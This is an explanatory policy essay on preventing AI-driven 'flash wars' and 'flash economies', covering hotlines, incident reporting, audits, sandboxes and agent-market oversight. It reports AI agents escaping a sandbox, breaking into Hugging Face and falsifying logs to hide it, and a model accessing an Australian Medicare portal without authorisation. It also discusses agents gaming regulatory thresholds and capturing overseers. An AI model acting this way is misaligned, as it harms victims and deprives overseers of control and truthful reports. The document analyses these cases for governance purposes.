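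An agreement on when autonomous weapons will hold fire would partly make up for militaries' inability to test their software against a rival's. Red could promise that its drones won't fire on an aircraft that merely locks its radar on them, without showing Blue its code. Blue could then program its own forces on that basis and watch whether Red kept the promise. But Red would still keep secret how its weapons respond to an attack, so the agreement would do more to prevent the first shot than to lower the response ratios after it.

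Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems, for example with lights, flags or radio signals. Officers on the other side would then know that a marked drone had no crew on board. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that this knowledge could calm leaders after a clash but also make an officer more willing to shoot. A mark also doesn't show whether a vehicle that can operate by itself is doing so at that moment, and players in RAND's wargame switched between autonomous settings in the middle of a crisis.

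Their third idea is to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas. Its great advantage over rules on software is that a rival can check compliance with satellites and radar. If both sides keep small drones 10 kilometres from a border, drones as fast as those in the earlier examples need about 13 minutes to cross the 20-kilometre gap, nearly as long as the 15-minute call. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses it in only 67 seconds, and the gap does nothing to delay a cyberattack. Governments may also refuse to keep these weapons out of the places they most want to defend, which are often where a clash is most likely.

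Horowitz and Scharre propose that governments commit to strict human control over nuclear launch decisions and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. Governments have made some progress on human control. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that people would remain in control of launch decisions. President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed at a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

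No outsider can verify this promise, because it concerns what happens inside a command system. But it is fairly believable because, as Singer points out, leaders have strong reasons to keep the power to launch for themselves. The promise does not cover the conventional weapons in most flash-war scenarios.

Most of these measures require little of governments, which makes them easier to agree on than a ban but limits what they can achieve. The US and Soviet navies accepted their rules in 1972 after years of collisions. Few encounters between autonomous weapons are publicly known, so militaries have less evidence about which rules they need and may feel less urgency to agree on them.

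### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Scharre made his 2015 remarks about flash war to delegates at these talks. A United Nations (2026) transcript records that the convention's expert group adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work.

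The member states then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to open negotiations on rules that could limit machines' ability to kill without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The American delegation proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines.

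The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally to get around its veto (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, they announced a compromise under which member states will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and experts will report back in 2028.

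The compromise leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, considered a binding protocol still possible because the experts may recommend one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

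Countries that have lost patience could negotiate outside the UN process. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the convention produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but that supporters of a landmine ban had to leave the UN process to get one. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, though over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might put some pressure on countries that didn't join. It would do less to prevent flash wars than to reduce civilian deaths, because two rivals are enough to create an escalation loop, and the countries with the most advanced weapons would be the most likely to refuse to join.

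Even a binding treaty might leave much of the problem unsolved. The talks deal mainly with the laws of war, which protect civilians, wounded soldiers and those who surrender. A drone could obey these laws and still return fire after a false alarm. A rule that a person must approve each attack would slow such an exchange, but might not cover decision aids. The provisional definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, so it would exclude software that recommends targets to a hurried officer.

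### The US-China AI incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a hotline specifically for AI. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent presented the proposal as a way to communicate rather than as anything like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US kept its export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, although China has long wanted to reopen that issue. China's official account of the talks did not mention the proposal.

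Trump and Xi agreed to a channel between their governments at the White House on 25 September. They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The leaders had not agreed on how the channel would work, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, still described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

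Little had changed by mid-November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent promised a direct channel for serious incidents and an exchange of good practice in testing AI models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public document named the channel's staff, defined a reportable incident or described what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical fault as an attack.

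Experts interviewed by VOA suggested some of the missing details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson argued that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

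Triolo's threshold could produce frequent alerts about minor intrusions, which would keep the staff in practice but might lead them to take alerts lightly. Chan's would produce few alerts, and some would come only after the damage. The 1971 treaty avoided part of this problem because a possible nuclear detonation is serious by any standard.

A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need rules obliging their AI companies to report incidents to the government. VOA reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. OpenAI says the attack ended on 13 July, and that it worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

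If the target had been a Chinese hospital network, China might have noticed the attack within hours, called Washington and heard, truthfully, that the US government knew nothing about it. A week later, Washington would have given a different explanation. The falsified logs could also have led American officials to give China a wrong account in good faith. The channel would still have been worth having, because a promise to investigate is better than silence, but a call would not have revealed the culprit in time to restrain an automatic counterattack.

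### After Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

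This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. Neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency Xinhua, which reported only a general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control. Udinmwen noted on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

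The word "major" matters most for a flash war, because the first shots are small in the scenarios that Scharre, Altmann and Sauer describe. Nobody would call a drone's return fire at a border a major military operation, and by the time the exchange is large enough to count as one, machines have already launched most of the attacks. A person also counts as "involved" if he spends a few seconds approving what a decision aid recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. He also thought that officials still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a conflict.

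No published account of the Shenzhen meeting specified what would trigger the incident channel or who would staff it. Trump opposed global rules on AI at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). New American limits on chip sales had also strained relations that week. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

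The United States and the Soviet Union had a working hotline ten weeks after signing the 1963 agreement, and its operators tested it every hour. The US-China channel needs a similar routine before an emergency, particularly since China has left calls on earlier lines unanswered. Staff who exchange a test message every day and compare notes on small incidents would at least know whom to call. Even so, the channel would mainly help with slow incidents and with the hours after a fast one.

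## Whether military crisis tools would work in an economy

A telephone call is too slow to interrupt weapons that respond every two seconds. The DAOs in Critch's flash economy take 150 days to reach almost every major company, which leaves time for thousands of calls, but it is less clear who would make them, what they would ask for, and whether the person who answered could do anything.

One can argue that military crisis tools would work in an economy, because firms misread one another as armies do and a communication line that staff have already tested saves time in any emergency. The US-China AI incident channel, which finance officials negotiated, gives this view some practical support because it could also cover civilian accidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the dialogue around the channel could serve as a confidence-building measure, according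 to VOA. But the channel connects two governments, and it is only arguable that a similar line would work between automated firms.

One argument against using military crisis tools in an economy is that hotlines depend on two parties who can identify each other and would both rather stop. Critch supports part of this argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where he traces the flash economy to competitive pressure. A conversation would not remove that pressure, though applying his argument to hotlines is a further inference.

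The view with the most published support is that economies need their own tools. Brunnermeier wants a separate market for people, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed rules for markets of AI agents. Critch welcomes Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a market in regulation, where competition to find good ways of controlling AI would help regulators keep pace with the technology.

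### Hotlines and central banks

The closest economic equivalent of a hotline is the swap line, a standing arrangement between central banks to lend each other currency. In 2008 many European banks had funded American investments with short-term dollar loans, and few lenders would renew those loans after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. The European Central Bank could create euros but not dollars, so the US Federal Reserve lent dollars to it and other central banks through swap lines.

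At $1.40 to the euro, for example, the ECB could exchange about €7.1 billion for $10 billion from the Federal Reserve. The ECB lent the dollars to European banks and bore the loss if a bank failed to repay. On an agreed date, the two central banks reversed the exchange at the same rate, and the ECB paid interest.

The Federal Reserve opened its first swap lines of the crisis in December 2007 and had 14 by the end of October 2008. At the peak in December 2008, foreign central banks owed it about $580 billion, and they repaid all of it. Six central banks, including the Federal Reserve, made their lines with one another permanent in 2013. When the pandemic caused another shortage of dollars, the Federal Reserve cut the cost of borrowing through these lines on Sunday 15 March 2020 and opened lines with nine more central banks four days later.

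The evidence that swap lines work is fairly good. The economists Saleem Bahaj and Ricardo Reis found that after a cut in the price of swap lines in November 2011, the cost of obtaining dollars through currency markets fell for currencies whose central banks had a line, compared with other currencies. But agreement among central bankers did not always calm markets. On 8 October 2008, six central banks announced interest-rate cuts together, and the S&P 500 fell by more than 7 percent the next day.

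Central banks resemble the two ends of a military hotline in that there are few of them, their heads meet regularly, and each can commit its institution quickly. But the Federal Reserve could also supply what the central banks calling it lacked. In a flash economy, goods are plentiful for most of the first year, so a central bank would have no shortage to relieve. Swap lines might help later, if governments shut down the DAOs and companies suddenly needed cash to pay human suppliers. The swap lines would make a halt less damaging but would not help anyone decide when to order one.

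A central bank can also bring private firms together. In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited major banks to discuss Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund close to collapse. Fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion and took control of the fund, although Bear Stearns refused to contribute. The New York Fed provided a place to meet but no money. The firms had a reason to cooperate because most of them expected to lose more if the fund collapsed. By contrast, a company that gave up its deals with a DAO would lose money immediately to help prevent a disaster that was still a year away.

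### Notification and two incidents in 2026

Militaries warn each other about missile tests and malfunctions. The economic counterpart is incident reporting. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of confirming it, and the European Union gives organisations 72 hours to report most leaks of personal data. Such rules seem to reduce harm a little. Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues estimated in 2011 that American state laws on disclosing data breaches had reduced the resulting identity theft by about 6 percent.

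Two incidents in 2026 tested how organisations notify each other when AI agents cause a problem. In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, apparently looking for solutions to a test. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Brunnermeier dates OpenAI's first public report to 21 July.

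A duty to report within 36 hours of finding out would have changed little, because OpenAI took a week to find out and then published within about a day. It might have helped if Hugging Face, the victim, had been able to send a description of the attack to every company that runs large numbers of agents and ask each to check its records. A central office could pass on such requests even if the victim didn't know who was responsible, a situation in which an ordinary hotline is useless.

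In the second incident, the victim did not know about the breach. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed non-public statistics. OpenAI says it reached no personal health records. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

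OpenAI emailed the government 84 days after the breach. It took 44 to 74 days to discover what its model had done, depending on when in August it found out, and then waited another 10 to 40 days to send the email. A 36-hour rule would have removed nearly all of that wait, but it would not have sped up the discovery.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". India also stayed silent for two days after its missile strayed into Pakistan in 2022. Organisations may hesitate to report an accident they can't yet explain, so a reporting rule should allow them to first report little more than that something has happened.

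The unread email is easier to fix. A government agency could publish a contact that staff monitor day and night, and AI companies could send it a test message every week, much as the operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline did.

Finding incidents is more expensive. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A small firm that runs agents could not afford such a search. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, but these reports would cover only the incidents that companies had found.

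In both cases, the agents did something their owner had not authorised, and the owner could investigate and apologise. A flash economy might have no such owner and no unauthorised act. A DAO may have no company behind it, and its contracts with miners and builders are deals that both sides wanted. A law on incident reporting would not cover these deals unless it treated rapid growth as a reportable incident.

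### Rules of conduct and position limits

Rules of conduct for software need exact numbers. Financial exchanges already set some of these through position limits, which cap how many contracts a single trader may hold so that nobody can corner a market.

In 1979 and early 1980, the Texan brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt and their partners bought so much silver that its price rose from about $6 an ounce to about $50. In January 1980, the New York exchange COMEX limited the size of positions and then banned most trades that opened new positions. By the end of March, silver had traded below $11. The limits probably helped end the squeeze, but rising interest rates also made it more expensive to hold silver with borrowed money. COMEX acted only after most of the price rise had happened.

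A government could similarly cap the share of rented computing power that any DAO may use. If the cap were 5 percent, a DAO with 12 percent could split into three copies with 4 percent each. Exchanges deal with this by adding up each owner's accounts, which requires knowing who the owners are. Copies might also act together without an owner's instructions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, note that pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market.

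Agents may also learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to vary the thresholds and keep them secret. Secrecy may not be enough, however. Writing about central banks, Brunnermeier argues that deliberate vagueness fails against AI agents that can learn how people think, and that only genuine randomness still works.

### Inspections and audits

Random audits would provide some of that randomness. Suppose an auditor has a 2 percent chance of examining each contract. A DAO that breaks a rule in 200 contracts has less than a 2 percent chance of escaping notice (0.98^200), but one that breaks it in a single huge contract has a 98 percent chance. Random audits are therefore good at catching small violations that add up over months, but auditors would have to select the largest contracts deliberately.

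It also matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and three colleagues described an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. Auditors in this group no longer depended on the factories for work. They received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors checked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

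This is strong evidence that well-designed inspections can change what firms do. But pollution is easier to measure than the aims of a DAO, which in Critch's story are spread across large, opaque networks of parameters. An auditor could check whom a DAO had paid, what it had built and how much computing power it had bought, but would have to infer its aims. Arms inspectors have much the same problem, because they can count launchers but can't rely on what they see of the software.

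### Exclusion zones and sandboxes

Horowitz and Scharre suggested keeping autonomous weapons out of certain areas. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar for AI agents, a "sandbox economy" where agents trade with one another behind a boundary. The boundary's permeability is how much events on one side can affect the other. To reduce permeability, agents could use their own currency, with people overseeing its exchange for ordinary money. A crash among the agents would then be less likely to spread to people's wages and savings.

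The paper acknowledges that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, because the agents could do nothing for people outside it. No single company or regulator can decide how permeable the boundary is, since that depends on what everyone does. If one company keeps its agents inside and its competitors let theirs out, the competitors may win its customers. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without a deliberate effort, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge.

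The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can escape even a small sandbox. OpenAI had meant to block direct internet access, but its agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. A boundary around a whole sector of the economy would have many more openings, and people on both sides would profit from widening them.

Financial regulators run sandboxes of a different kind, where selected firms test new products under supervision. Economists led by Giulio Cornelli found that British firms raised about 15 percent more capital after they entered one. Firms evidently benefit from taking part, so they might join a similar trial for AI agents. The finding is of little use for judging containment, however, because the British sandbox does not try to keep firms away from real customers. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with small trials, such as having agents manage a university's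 energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

### Who would be on the other end of the line

A hotline between two governments needs only one line. Connecting every party directly to every other would take 10 lines for 5 DAOs, 1,770 for 60 DAOs, and more than two million for 60 DAOs and 2,000 companies. A central office could connect all of them with 2,060 lines, so the number of parties alone doesn't rule out a hotline. But callers would want the office to act on their reports, so it would need the powers of a regulator, and probably of regulators in several countries.

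Some calls would reach nobody, because some organisations have no visible owner. In September 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, whose members ran a trading platform by voting with digital tokens. The DAO had no office, so the regulator delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The DAO never defended itself, and in June 2023 a judge ordered it to pay about $640,000 and shut down its website. Courts can act against such an organisation, but this case took more than eight months. In Critch's story, a DAO is building thousands of free houses a day by that point.

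Competitors may also break the law by talking. The two sellers of the book about flies could have ended their pricing loop with one email. One could legally have warned the other that its program was faulty, but they could not legally have agreed on a new price. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with fixing prices with other sellers and using pricing software to carry out the agreement. He pleaded guilty. Automated firms that agreed to expand more slowly could face similar charges, because an agreement to produce less also tends to raise prices.

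Governments can make exceptions to competition law for safety. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. Companies could probably warn one another about dangerous agents for the same reason. An agreement to slow down together would be harder to permit and might need a new law, because informal approval from an American regulator would not make it legal.

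Even people who could legally raise the alarm may prefer not to. A general who ends a clash saves his own troops, but a chief executive who reports a DAO may lose a cheap supplier while competitors who stay silent keep theirs. Suppose a company gains $10 million by staying silent, and regulators catch one silent company in five. A fine would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. It may be easier to give the duty to report to someone who gains less from the deals, such as an auditor paid a fixed fee.

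### Proposals for markets of AI agents

Most published proposals for governing AI agents are better at stopping a sudden failure than at stopping a flash economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three tiers of oversight, in which AI overseers would watch the market in real time, automated systems would freeze suspicious accounts and gather evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds circuit breakers that start with mild measures, such as higher transaction costs for the fastest agents, and can go as far as pausing all non-essential activity.

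These measures could contain a crash among agents within seconds. They would do less about contracts that satisfy everyone involved, because those don't look suspicious. A small tax on each interaction between agents, which the second paper also discusses, has the same limitation. At one cent per message, an agent that sends 10 million messages a day would pay $100,000 and have good reason to slow down, but a DAO that needs 500 messages to arrange a mine would pay only $5.

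Other parts of *Distributional AGI Safety* deal with slow drift. Tomašev and colleagues are concerned that many limited agents could together become able to do any task a person can, with no clear moment when this happens. They recommend watching how fast the abilities of groups of agents grow and whether some groups form lasting clusters. They also propose limits and taxes on agents that accumulate too much computing power. They warn that if connecting agents to businesses becomes almost free, the agent economy could grow faster than the systems meant to keep it safe. This would resemble the first months of a flash economy, although they do not claim it would end in extinction.

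*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also argues that safety checks on individual agents aren't enough, because agents can do more together than separately. It proposes monitoring the whole system and designing safety certificates so that agents that follow the rules aren't at a disadvantage. Otherwise, competition would undermine the rules by pushing business towards agents without certificates, which avoid the costs of safety.

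| Measure | Against sudden failure | Against slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic freezes and circuit breakers | Strong, if the trigger is right | Weak, because popular deals set off no alarm |
| Tax on each interaction | Slows floods of messages | Hardly affects a few large contracts |
| Identity tied to a legal owner | Helps to find who is responsible | Lets regulators add up what one owner controls |
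| Caps and taxes on computing power | Limit the damage one group can do | Strong, if agents can't split up to avoid them |
| Monitoring of growth rates | Too slow for a crash | Strong, if someone acts on the warning |

Nobody has tried these measures on an economy of capable agents, and many of them still need to be developed. They also depend on a central registry and on overseers whom powerful people, or the agents themselves, might gain control over. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger but leave open how to prevent it. In Critch's story, DAOs win over homeowners with gifts, and they could do the same with a registry's staff.

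Most of the proposed monitoring also concerns what agents do to one another, but people lose control in a flash economy because they come to depend on the agents. Regulators could test for that dependence directly. Brunnermeier recommends that stress tests of the financial system include a scenario for markets with AI traders. A wider test could estimate how much of a country's food, housing and payments would continue if every automated firm stopped for a week. If the estimate fell from 95 percent to 80 percent within two months, the government would have a reason to act before anyone had been harmed.

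### Days 30, 90 and 150

The table shows what could trigger each of the five tools and who would act, assuming governments already had the legal powers for all five before day 1 of Critch's flash economy.

| Tool | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Nothing to call about | A stock exchange calls the securities regulator about accounts that are nearly always right | Finance ministers call one another about DAO contracts in every industry |
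| Notification | Developers register the first five DAOs | Computing companies report unusually large orders to a regulator | Companies report how many of their contracts DAOs arranged |
| Rules of conduct | DAOs must name their owners in every email | A cap on computing power takes effect | A cap on each DAO's share of an industry takes effect |
| Inspection | A regulator examines CoinMart's bargaining software | Auditors follow payments to the anonymous news sites | Inspectors visit planned mines and factories |
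| Exclusion zone | DAOs may work only in a few trial industries | DAOs may not buy shares | Governments refuse permits for defended sites |

On day 30 the tools would cost little to use, but nobody would have an obvious reason to use them, because there are only five DAOs and they arrange ordinary business deals. A regulator could call CoinMart, but the company might not know who is running its free software and couldn't take it back. A general rule requiring automated firms to register would have to be in force already, since these five would not seem important enough to justify a new one.

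By day 90 there are warning signs, but no one party sees them all. The exchange knows about the trading profits, and the computing companies know about the orders. Over the next ten days, some companies find their secrets on news sites. The sites are anonymous and the leaks are true, so these companies would struggle to know whom to call or what to allege. Someone would have to receive reports from all these parties to notice that DAOs were behind the events. At this stage, a shared office for incident reports would be more useful than a direct line between any two parties.

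By day 150 some executives and intelligence agencies know how far the DAOs have spread. An intelligence agency could alert its finance minister, who could call the ministers of other large economies. This call would most closely resemble one on a military hotline, because a few governments with real authority would be talking to one another. But each government's own companies would be telling it that business had never been better. A government that acted alone might also drive the DAOs, and the boom, to a neighbouring country.

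A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Suppose DAOs arrange 0.01 percent of large companies' contracts on day 30 and this share doubles every ten days. It would reach 0.08 percent on day 60, 0.64 percent on day 90, about 5 percent on day 120 and 41 percent on day 150. If a rule alerted governments at 5 percent and they took 60 days to agree on a response, they would act on day 180, after construction had begun. A rule triggered by an eightfold increase within 30 days would alert them on day 60, and they could act on day 120.

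Reacting to growth would also produce many false alarms, since a small new service can easily grow eightfold in a month. If 200 harmless services a year grew that fast, a government that halted them all would soon have to abandon the rule. It could instead require registration and an audit at the first alarm, and save tougher limits for services that kept growing. In this example, the DAOs' share would grow eightfold again by day 90. They would still arrange fewer than 1 in 100 contracts at that point, and companies could manage without them.

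If governments missed these warnings, they could still refuse building permits and mining licences on day 150. To do this, officials would not have to understand the DAOs' software or prove harm. A mine normally takes years to approve, but Critch's timeline requires officials to approve many within weeks. They might do so if voters wanted the jobs and free goods, and by then the DAOs would be very good at working out what each official wanted to hear.
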